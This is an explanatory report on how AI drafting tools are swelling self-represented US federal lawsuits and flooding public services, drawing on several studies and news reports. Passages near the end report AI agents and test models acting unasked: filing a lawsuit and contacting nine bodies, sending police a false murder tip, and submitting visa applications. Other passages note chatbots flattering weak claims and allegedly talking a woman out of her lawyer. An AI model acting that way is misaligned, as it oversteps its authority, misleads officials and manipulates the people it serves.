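The facts in a federal complaint must make the claim plausible, while most state courts accept a complaint that only tells the other side what the dispute is about. A worker who writes only that her employer fired her because of her age has stated a conclusion. She needs to add facts that support it, such as what her manager said and who replaced her. A chatbot can easily suggest a statute and a reason for suing in federal court, but the worker has to supply these facts herself.

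Filing a lawsuit in federal court costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). People who declare under penalty of perjury that they cannot afford the fee can ask to file without paying it first.

Since the Supreme Court decided *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), federal judges have had to read self-represented filings generously. They overlook technical defects and look for a valid claim even if the writer has used the wrong legal terms. A judge therefore has to search a long, confused complaint for any valid claim, as a German social court judge does.

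Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a University of Chicago study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

### From 23,000 cases a year to 41,000

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, leaving out prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. The years in the table are federal fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

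| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–22 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–22 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

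In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a new policy in one or two courts cannot explain the increase.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found much the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, and the share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards, with no statistically significant jump at the release itself. People gradually taking up a new tool would produce this pattern, but so would any other cause that grew stronger over the same years.

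Vermont had by far the largest increase, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from people asking a judge to order the US immigration agency to decide an application it had delayed. From 2023, online groups of applicants shared instructions for using AI to write the papers and for suing in Vermont, which has a small, fast court. One guide on Reddit described having Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it.

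These applicants had a specific grievance, and AI helped at least some of them act on it. But some would have sued in another state anyway. Shared instructions can also bring in many filings without AI, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner found. The Reddit guide dates from December 2024, after Vermont's busiest year had ended. Vermont raised the national share by less than half a percentage point.

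### Who goes without a lawyer

To predict where AI should matter most, Shah and Levy treat a lawsuit as something a person can either buy from a lawyer or make at home. Let *R* be the amount a person can expect to win with a lawyer, *S* the amount without one, *e* the cost of doing the work alone, and *f* the lawyer's fee. Someone who has decided to sue hires a lawyer when

(*R* − *S*) + *e* > *f*

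The left side is the lawyer's value to the client, which is the extra winnings plus the effort saved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman expects to win $20,000 with a lawyer and $12,000 alone, and that she values the effort of doing the work herself at $4,000. The lawyer is worth $12,000 to her, so she hires one for a fee of $10,000. If a chatbot raises what she expects to win alone to $13,000 and cuts her effort to $1,000, the lawyer is worth only $8,000, less than the fee, and she sues alone.

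AI can also lead people to sue who otherwise would not have. A man might expect to win $6,000 with a lawyer who charges $10,000, or $2,000 on his own after work that would cost him $4,000. He would lose money either way. If a chatbot reduces the cost of that work to $1,000, he gains $1,000 by filing on his own.

Most of the growth seems to come from people like him. If plaintiffs were mainly dropping their lawyers, represented cases should have fallen sharply, but Shah and Levy found no fall. Cohen-Sasson found that represented filings fell by about 1,000 a quarter while self-represented filings rose by about 2,300, so people who dropped their lawyers could account for less than half of the increase. Neither study follows individuals, however, so new represented cases may hide some plaintiffs who dropped their lawyers.

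The model predicts the largest effect in types of case where many people were already close to going without a lawyer. Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT, then split them into two groups with about the same number of cases. The "simple" group includes civil rights (where 51% of cases had a self-represented party), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The "complex" group includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex group.

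Cohen-Sasson's figures, which use broader categories, show a similar contrast. The share of civil rights cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 28.2% to 35.6%, while the share hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

### More activity in each case

The extra cases would add less to the courts' work if judges could dispose of them quickly. To find out whether they could, Shah and Levy matched their cases to 46 million docket entries, each recording one event, such as a motion, a response or an order.

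Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because many recent cases are still open. Suppose half of all cases take six months and the other half take eighteen. Cases filed long ago lasted a year on average. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have finished. A researcher who looked only at finished cases would wrongly conclude that the courts had become twice as fast.

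Shah and Levy correct for this by observing every case for the same length of time. They choose a window of *W* days, usually 180, and drop every case filed less than *W* days before the end of 2025. They then count only what happened in the first *W* days of each remaining case. The share finished within *t* days, where *t* is no more than *W*, is

(cases observed for at least *W* days that ended within *t* days) ÷ (all cases observed for at least *W* days)

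In the example, this gives 50% at six months for old and new cases alike. The method cannot show what happens later in a case. A longer window would show more, but it would exclude the newest cases, which are the most likely to involve AI.

With this correction, self-represented cases ended no faster or slower than before the pandemic, but they involved more activity. Cases filed between April and June 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because the number of cases had also risen, each court recorded 158% more entries from self-represented cases than before. These figures cover 54 of the 94 district courts, which handle about 80% of self-represented cases.

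Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Among self-represented cases, almost all the increase was in the simple group, where entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In the complex group they rose only from 19.0 to 19.2.

Docket entries are a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling order counts as much as a 400-page brief. Lawyers who defend companies describe the extra work more directly in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). Kristin White of Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, said these pro se cases can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements and file more motions. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw said some opponents had answered her filings within an hour.

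Fisher Phillips found that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025, and Seyfarth Shaw found a 69% rise in suits under the Fair Housing Act in the first nine months of that year. Both figures are well above the 32% rise in all self-represented cases in fiscal 2025. Both law firms sell defence work, so they benefit if employers and landlords worry about these suits, but anyone can check their counts against court records.

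### How the cases end

The next table shows how Shah and Levy classify self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The mix of outcomes changed little, although easier filing might have been expected to bring in weaker cases. Because the number of cases roughly doubled, so did the number of settlements, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Shah and Levy do not report what people received in these settlements.

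The table covers cases from all self-represented litigants, whether or not they used AI. Cohen-Sasson tried to separate those who used AI from those who did not by examining 12,842 complaints from plaintiffs without lawyers. The study was limited to civil rights and "other statutory" matters, a mixed category of claims under federal statutes, because these two fields had grown fastest.

The method scores each complaint on three features typical of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints whose average rank across the three is in roughly the top quarter. Some people write like this without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share flagged among complaints filed before ChatGPT existed. This leaves 13.9% of complaints written freely and 4.3% of those on official forms, which have less room for a chatbot's prose.

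Flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of unflagged complaints. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%).

The flagged complaints' higher dismissal rate is compatible with the small change in the overall mix of outcomes. If 13.9% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, they raise the overall rate by only about one point (0.139 × 7.5). Shah and Levy found a rise of three points across all types of case.

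The two studies also count wins differently. Shah and Levy's figure of under 1% is a share of all cases that ended within 180 days, including settlements and dismissals. Cohen-Sasson counts only cases with a clear judgment for one side, and finds that plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the others. Those percentages work out to about 3 wins in 47 cases and 28 in 333, too few to show any real difference.

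Cohen-Sasson includes only cases that have ended and does not follow each for the same length of time, which may exaggerate the gap in dismissals. Flagged complaints became more common each year, so they are newer on average, and newer cases that have already ended are disproportionately ones that judges dismissed early. A comparison using Shah and Levy's fixed window would show how much of the gap remains.

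Even a real gap would not mean that chatbots make a given case worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without the facts a federal complaint needs, that easier drafting may bring in weaker cases, and that chatbots' tendency to agree with users may make a poor claim seem strong. Missing facts would be a drafting fault, but weaker cases would produce the same gap even if every complaint were well written.

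Results in individual cases have varied. Nan Zhong, a software manager whose son was rejected by four universities, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing with the help of AI. He called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and in August 2026 he partly defeated an attempt to have one of his suits dismissed. In the same article, James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long complaints in one case, probably with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case, though Tyminski thought a lawyer could have won her something.

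### Testing 1,600 complaints for AI text

Shah and Levy also used Pangram, a commercial detector, to look for AI text in 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram reported any likelihood of AI writing.

One of the 800 complaints from before 2023 was a hit. The share of hits then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the true share in early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

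The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, although both Georgetown Law and Law360 Pulse describe the results as applying to self-represented filings. It comes from a free public archive of court documents. A browser extension, used mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, automatically uploads the documents its users open. Complaints by people without lawyers are under-represented. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the AI-written share of all complaints is above 18%. The 18% figure could also be too high, because journalists and researchers interested in AI may have opened, and so uploaded, more AI-written complaints in recent years.

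State courts may already receive more AI text than federal courts do. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. They adjusted their detectors for court documents because ordinary detectors work poorly on legal vocabulary and standard phrases.

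### The Georgetown critique

AI writing and self-represented lawsuits increased together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Georgetown Law raised this objection, among others, to Shah and Levy's study in July 2026. Shah and Levy say in their introduction that the study does not identify a causal effect, but in their conclusion they describe the increase as "technology-driven".

Recovery from the pandemic explains little of the later increase in filings, although Georgetown Law correctly points out that filings were already rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as courts recovered. The self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and reached 19.9% by 2025. These figures come from the federal database of individual cases and are somewhat higher than those in the table above.

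Debt is another explanation, though probably not a sufficient one by itself. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind. Georgetown Law argues that creditors sue people who cannot pay and who cannot afford a lawyer. This would add self-represented defendants, but their number fell. People in financial trouble may also sue more often, for example to stop a foreclosure. However, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards, according to Cohen-Sasson. The number who paid the fee therefore rose by about 70%, and the number with a waiver by only about 30%. Poverty alone would probably have made the number with a waiver grow faster, although many people who can pay the $405 fee still cannot afford a lawyer.

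The last major recession provides better support for the economic explanation. Georgetown Law calculates from Shah and Levy's data that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, citing official figures in Law360 Pulse, puts the rise from 2007 to 2013 at nearly 13%. On either figure, hard times can bring more people to court without lawyers. But filings in 2025 were 79% above their long-run average, when unemployment was below 5%, compared with a high of 10% in 2009. If hardship were the main cause of the 2025 rise, a much milder downturn would have had a larger effect than the recession did.

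Georgetown Law also questions the comparison of simple and complex cases, because different people bring them. Patent holders earn $256,000 a year on average and can pay for lawyers, unlike most people in a dispute over a foreclosure. The model described above supports this objection, because a rise in the lawyer's fee *f*, or a fall in what people can afford, would lead the same people to go without a lawyer as access to a chatbot would. Either AI or financial pressure could therefore explain the concentration in simple cases. The extra docket entries are harder to attribute to financial pressure, since having less money does not obviously lead people to file more motions.

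The largest yearly rise came in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back federal enforcement. By that October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and went on to lose about 70% of its lawyers. Georgetown Law argues that when enforcement weakens, companies behave worse and their victims have to sue for themselves. This can explain only part of the increase, because fiscal 2024 ended almost four months before Trump took office. By then filings were already about 8,300 above their long-run average, which is 45% of the total rise to 2025. The cutbacks may well have contributed to the remaining 55%.

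Immigration enforcement may be another cause. Colorado's federal court expects about 7,000 civil filings in 2026, twice its usual number. The judge who made the forecast cited both petitions from detained immigrants and lawsuits written with AI, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Shah and Levy include the detained immigrants' petitions in their simple group.

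The critique of the detector is less convincing. Georgetown Law objects that Pangram is a secret algorithm and that the benchmark cited for its accuracy did not use legal text. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 are a test on legal text, and Pangram made only one apparent mistake on them. Georgetown Law also cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. That could still be a problem here, because the sample contains few self-represented plaintiffs. It also cites evidence that detectors miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own, but such errors would make the true share higher than 18%. The growth in self-represented cases is measured from court records, so it does not depend on the detector.

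The last objection is that the study blames poor people for burdening the courts. Its tone gives grounds for this, since the study opens with a magazine editor comparing a flood of AI-written stories to "a room of screaming toddlers". Georgetown Law is right that Shah and Levy do not show that the new cases are weaker, and that people with lawyers are filing more too. Represented cases account for 41% of the growth in civil filings by Shah and Levy's count, and creditors' bulk lawsuits add to the load in state courts.

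But Georgetown Law goes too far in suggesting that outcomes are improving for people without lawyers. It mentions that losses fell six points and settlements rose three, but not that dismissals also rose three. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court, rather than restricting these litigants.

The critique ends by arguing that people use AI because they have no other choice. Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer in New York, makes a similar point in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. A 2017 law guarantees a free lawyer to poor tenants facing eviction in the city, but up to half still come to court without one.

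AI remains the most plausible main cause of the rise in federal cases, because the other explanations fit only some of the years or some of the cases. The number of people who sued only because of AI is unknown, and Tashea told Law360 Pulse that "no one has been able to answer that question".

### Invented citations

American courts, like those in Germany, receive filings that cite judgments a chatbot has made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found that someone had misused AI. The database recorded 2 such rulings in February 2025 and 52 in February 2026, according to Strom. Part of that rise may come from judges checking more carefully. In June 2026, lawyers also reported invented citations and long-discredited arguments in a wave of suits by people representing themselves against companies that collect mortgage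 payments (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*).

Lawyers also cite invented cases, even though they should know how to check a citation. Harry Surden, a law professor, told a conference in April 2026 that federal courts had recorded at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers doing this (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

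Judges seldom fine people who represent themselves. By March 2026, Charlotin's database listed at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States given financial penalties over their use of AI since mid-2023, more than half of them since December 2025. Charlotin told Strom that invented citations were often one of several reasons for a penalty, and that many of these people were also abusive litigants.

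Even a large penalty may not deter a determined litigant. The largest in the database, more than $66,000, was imposed on a plaintiff who had been suing the organisations that run the internet's address system over his claim to names such as "a.com". The defendants' lawyers had asked for more than $210,000 for the time they spent looking up false citations and answering his motions. He appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed, including at least two that the judge had criticised for invented cases.

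### Disclosure and limits on repeat filers

Some courts require people to disclose their use of AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Courts or bar associations in 38 states have issued policies or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The rules can differ from one judge to the next, which makes them hard to follow without a lawyer.

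A judge who reads a disclosure of AI use knows to check the citations, but not which ones are false. Disclosure also depends on litigants' honesty, and someone who used AI carefully and disclosed it may attract more suspicion than someone who hid it. Requiring litigants to attach a copy of every judgment they cite would deal with invented cases more directly, because they would discover that a case did not exist when they tried to find it. However, the court would receive even more paper.

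Others want to hold chatbot makers responsible. In early 2026 New York legislators were considering a bill that would bar AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of tools that did. An insurer sued OpenAI that March, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

Judges can also limit what one person files by striking out documents, dismissing a case or ordering a persistent litigant to ask permission before filing again. Law360 Pulse reports that Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that a Florida state appeal court went further in November 2026, barring a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more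 in his case on his own behalf. He had allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated.

Such orders work against individuals who file repeatedly, but most people who use AI do not seem to do that. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of other complaints. A court cannot identify these plaintiffs as a problem in advance, and many of them may have only one lawsuit to bring.

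## What the cases share and where they differ

Each judge or caseworker who blames AI for a heavier workload sees only one service. In August 2026 Schmitz and colleagues published a survey of such reports from 12 countries, including Estonia, Singapore, Brazil and the United States. They kept 84 cases of possible agentic flooding.

### Searching 12 countries

In every country, the researchers looked at the same 13 fields of government, including tax, housing, health and the courts. For each field in each country, they asked Google's language model Gemini to search the web and list services that AI might be flooding. This produced 2,288 candidates, and a human reviewer removed 78. For each remaining candidate, Gemini looked for evidence, filled in a standard record and then criticised its own work, for up to five rounds. One of the three researchers made the final decision on every case. The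 model cost about $200 to run.

A case had to pass three tests:

1. AI could plausibly make this particular service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

The third test excluded the most candidates. The 84 survivors came from 11 jurisdictions, so one country apparently had none.

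The human reviewer agreed with Gemini's recommendation for 98% of the services. This is only partly reassuring, because Gemini recommended removing 95% of them and most were presumably easy to reject. Nobody else coded the cases independently. All the prompts were in English, and Gemini may have been worse at finding evidence in other languages.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the surge came from AI's ability to produce legally fluent text cheaply. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests became more numerous in 50 cases (60%), more complex in 76 (90%) and both in 42 (50%). That leaves 34 cases in which requests became only more complex and eight in which they became only more numerous.

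Nineteen cases came from courts and legal services, 10 from regulators' complaint desks and nine from benefits. Most of the people involved acted in good faith. The exceptions include Brazilians who claimed disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and American campaigns that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

### What the survey cannot measure

About 4% of the candidates passed the tests, but this is not an estimate of the share of public services that AI has flooded. The candidates came from a Gemini search for services that might be affected, not from a random sample, and nobody counted the services without a surge. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures covering several years. Schmitz and colleagues accept that their method cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused.

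They argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, and an agency that wants more staff or fewer requests has a reason to believe the explanation. Australia's ministers blamed bots for information requests, although their own officials had no figures. The dataset lists that case as a rise in the number of requests, but the most specific official evidence was about long, hard-to-understand requests.

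The third test also misses AI use that leaves no trace in the text. If agents completed thousands of tax returns containing only figures, the tax office could notice only a rise in the number of returns, which it might attribute to a publicity campaign or a change in the law. The 87% figure may therefore partly reflect what officials can recognise.

Records of what people ask AI to do could fill some of this gap. Google researchers cited by Schmitz and colleagues classified about 1% of requests to Gemini as help with government. Many of those requests presumably never led to a submission.

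### Agents that file by themselves

Schmitz and colleagues found almost no sign of agents working through official websites unaided. One likely reason is that the websites are hard for software to use. For *RADAR*, a World Bank study, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) asked chatbots about 20 public services in 166 countries and sent agents to find the official page for one service, usually ordering a birth certificate. The chatbots scored higher than the agents in every country, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. The two scores use different criteria, so the size of the gap means little. The agents only had to reach the service, not complete an application. The tests date from around March 2026, and newer agents may do better.

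The best-documented case since August comes from South Carolina. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business, had given an agent based on Meta's Muse access to the business's Facebook pages. Meta disabled the pages because it suspected the agent was a hacker. On 16 November a lawsuit seeking $75,000 from Meta reached a county court. Thomas said that he had "done nothing in this case" and that the agent had filed all of it.

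Koebler obtained the complaint from the court, so the lawsuit is real. The claim that the agent acted alone at every step is harder to verify, because the main evidence for it is Thomas's word. Thomas got his pages back soon after Senator Tim Scott's office took up the matter. The senator's staff had listed the agent, "Baby Mia", as someone to keep informed.

Besides the court and the senator, the agent contacted Thomas's representative in Congress, two federal regulators, the FBI, the White House, California's attorney general and the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. So one locked Facebook account created work for at least nine organisations. If many people used agents this way, the total number of complaints could multiply even though each recipient received only a few more.

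Anthropic's tests of its own models produced other examples. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another test model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

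These submissions show that models can already complete and send some official forms without help, but they are not evidence of how people use agents, because no member of the public wanted them. Weiss's program also completed and sent forms without help in 2019, but only on a website Weiss had written the script for, whereas Claude chose its own task on a randomly assigned page.

Reports from institutions are still mostly about text. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party said AI had helped create half of the emails received, according to *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of the British newspaper's report.

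### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also offer a risk matrix of 13 factors for judging how exposed a service is. Five concern the likelihood of a flood: what agents can do, how many people have access to them, how easily an agent can use the service's website, how much effort a submission used to take, and what the person stands to gain. The other eight concern the damage. They include spare capacity, legal duties to process each submission, budgets that assume many eligible people will never apply, and the cost of each successful claim.

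Schmitz and colleagues mainly argue that services offering money behind complicated procedures, such as court claims and tax returns, face the greatest risk. This follows from the filing rule, because AI cannot bring many more people to a service that was already easy to use, and few people will bother with one that offers them little, however easy it becomes. Both conditions can be checked now, without forecasting AI progress. But the matrix is based on theory and earlier surges in demand. They did not score their own 84 cases with it, so its predictions remain untested.

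Germany's social courts fit the claim well. A successful claimant may keep a flat or an income, filing is free, and a good submission used to require legal knowledge that few claimants had. The likely damage is also high because judges must read everything and establish the facts themselves. But urgent applications have risen far faster than ordinary suits, and a matrix that gives the whole court one score would not show this difference. Officials would need to score each procedure separately, including how quickly it can benefit the claimant.

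Australian information requests fit the matrix less well. A request can be one sentence long and usually brings the requester no money, so AI should have led to few extra requests. The number still rose by 25% in 2024–25. Either the matrix gives too little weight to political and personal motives, or AI was not the main cause of the rise. The matrix is more useful here for judging the damage, since institutions must search and reply each time, which takes nearly 30 hours on average.

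In the Dutch property tax cases, the risk of mass objections depended on who gained from them. An objection might save the homeowner only a few euros a year, but before the 2024 reform it could earn a claims firm several hundred. An official who considered only the homeowner's savings would not have predicted how many objections were filed.

### The seven groups compared

The table covers the main examples in each group. "Evidence for AI" means evidence that AI caused the change, not just that some people used it.

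| Group | Who files | Duty of the institution | Fee | Identity check | Volume or length | Evidence for AI | Known effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments, US | Residents, and campaigns using their names | Consider relevant points | None | Usually none | Volume | Weak | Influence on the South Coast vote unproven |
| Information requests, Australia and Britain | Individuals, reporters, campaigns | Answer each request or justify a refusal | None | Name required in Britain, not in Australia | Both | Moderate for length, weak for volume | No figures for AI-written requests |
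| Consumer complaints, US | Consumers, credit repair firms | Forward to the company, which responds | None | Email and phone, since June 2026 | Mainly volume | Moderate for a minority of the rise | More relief in 2025, but for a smaller share |
| Ombudsmen, Britain | Customers, tenants, claims firms | Investigate and decide | None, except for claims firms | Firm or landlord can check its records | Both | Moderate for length, weak for volume | Little sign of weaker housing complaints |
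| Filing companies, Netherlands | Firms acting for homeowners | Decide each objection | None | Municipality can check its records | Volume | Very weak | Firms won half as often as others in 2023 |
| Free tribunals, Germany and Britain | Mostly people without lawyers | Decide, and in Germany also establish the facts | None | Opponent can check its records | Both | Strong for urgent remedies, weaker for other claims | No clear change in Saxony |
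| Federal courts, US | Plaintiffs without lawyers | Decide, reading filings generously | $405, with waivers | Signed filing, which the opponent can challenge | Both | Strong but indirect | More settlements, similar mix of results |

The evidence is strongest in courts and tribunals, partly because they count each kind of procedure separately. A hundredfold rise in one obscure application is easier to interpret than a 14% rise in requests on all subjects. The evidence is weak for public comments and for the number of Australian information requests, yet politicians cited those cases to support California's SB 1159 and Australia's proposed fees.

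A fee does not reliably separate the groups either. US federal courts charge $405, yet lawsuits filed there without lawyers have almost doubled. The fee did not prevent this because it is small compared with what many plaintiffs hope to win, and because writing a complaint used to be the larger obstacle.

### False names

Once a comment on a proposed rule is filed, the person named on it does not have to attend a hearing, answer questions or collect any money, and may never learn that the comment exists. A campaign can therefore benefit from using a stranger's name, as the broadband industry's contractors did in 2017.

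Suing in a stranger's name would rarely be worth the trouble. Any damages would belong to the stranger, the court would expect the stranger to take part, and an employer would know whether the stranger had ever worked there. Someone who wants to cheat in an individual case has more reason to falsify the evidence, as with the Brazilian medical certificates, which a check of the claimant's identity would not have caught.

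Consumer complaints fall in between. A credit repair firm can complain in the name of a real customer who has never read the letter and may not have agreed to what it says. That customer benefits if the credit bureau deletes a debt from their credit report.

### How many people filed

The number of objectors can matter to elected officials, such as those on the South Coast board. In court, the number of other claimants normally has no bearing on whether a particular claim is right. If a thousand tenants complain of damp, each still has to show that the landlord failed to deal with it, and the other 999 complaints mainly lengthen the wait. Regulators need to know both how many people have complained and how strong each complaint is, because a complaint that is weak by itself may be part of a pattern worth investigating.

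Planning decisions are supposed to depend on a proposal's merits, but the people making them may be politicians. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a go-kart track in Sydney whose lease was threatened because others wanted to use its car park. After the operators appealed on social media, supporters sent the City of Sydney 3,682 submissions, when the previous record was 800. AI helped with the writing, though a popular campaign might have broken the record without it.

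The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 3,682 submissions, which averaged about 94 words each and totalled 345,000. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 23 hours, so most of the 45 days would have to be spent on other work, such as registering and answering each one. Almost all the submissions supported the track. A planner looking for a new fact about parking might find it in one of them, while a councillor facing re-election might need to know only how many there were.

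## How institutions sort, limit and authenticate submissions

When an institution receives more submissions than its staff can read, it can try to recognise AI text, use software to read submissions, check who is sending them, make filing harder or redesign the service. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments responded in 56% of 84 cases of possible flooding with submissions. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), made filing harder in 14 (17%) and redesigned part of the service in 13 (15%).

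Most of these measures were small. Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates in claims for temporary disability benefit. British officials used AI to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans. South Korea introduced a service that checks whether court case numbers are genuine, which the survey counts as redesign. During a consultation on Japan's national energy plan, the authorities blocked submissions based on their IP address.

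Japan's measure deals only with the number of submissions, and a determined sender can get around it. When a federal website blocked Weiss's comment program in 2019, the program kept submitting comments from IP addresses in two other cities. A block can also shut out innocent people, because everyone in an office or library may share one address. Brazil's check is more precise because it tests the evidence, so it doesn't affect an honest claimant who used a chatbot to write the covering letter. Asking the named doctor to confirm each certificate would be even more reliable, but slower.

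### Why friction tends to come first

An agency that already takes payments can add a fee quickly, and one with a website can close an online form the same day. Redesigning a service can take years and may need new legislation and the cooperation of several agencies, while hiring needs a budget. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to add friction once a surge has begun, because other measures would not be ready in time.

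Their own count does not yet show this pattern, since it has 21 cases of AI tools and 14 of friction. Most of the tools handle a single step, such as sorting comments, so an agency can add one without changing anyone's rights. The count also doesn't record which measure came first in each case.

The survey also does not measure whether the responses worked. It describes Australia's fee for information requests as apparently effective, but that fee never came into force.

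### Detecting AI-written text

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 18% of the text of American financial complaints in 2024. If a complaints body receives 10,000 filings and AI wrote 18% of them, 1,800 are AI-written and 8,200 are written by people. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 1,620 filings correctly and 82 wrongly, so about 95% of its flags will be right.

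If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human text, the wrong flags rise to 410, and one flag in five falls on someone who wrote their own complaint. The result also depends on how common AI writing is. If AI had written only 2% of the filings, the same detector would flag 180 correctly and 490 wrongly, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The best detectors now do much better than this on text written entirely by AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram, although the study found that general-purpose models can match its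 detector at a lower price. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

At those error rates, the complaints body would get 1,746 correct flags and about one wrong one. Real complaints would probably be harder to classify. On recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, the general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5%, though AI may have written some of those articles. Complaints also tend to mix human and machine work, because the chatbot writes up the customer's own story. When AI prose expressed a person's ideas, the leading models recognised the prose as AI-written only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of the texts they missed had been only lightly edited.

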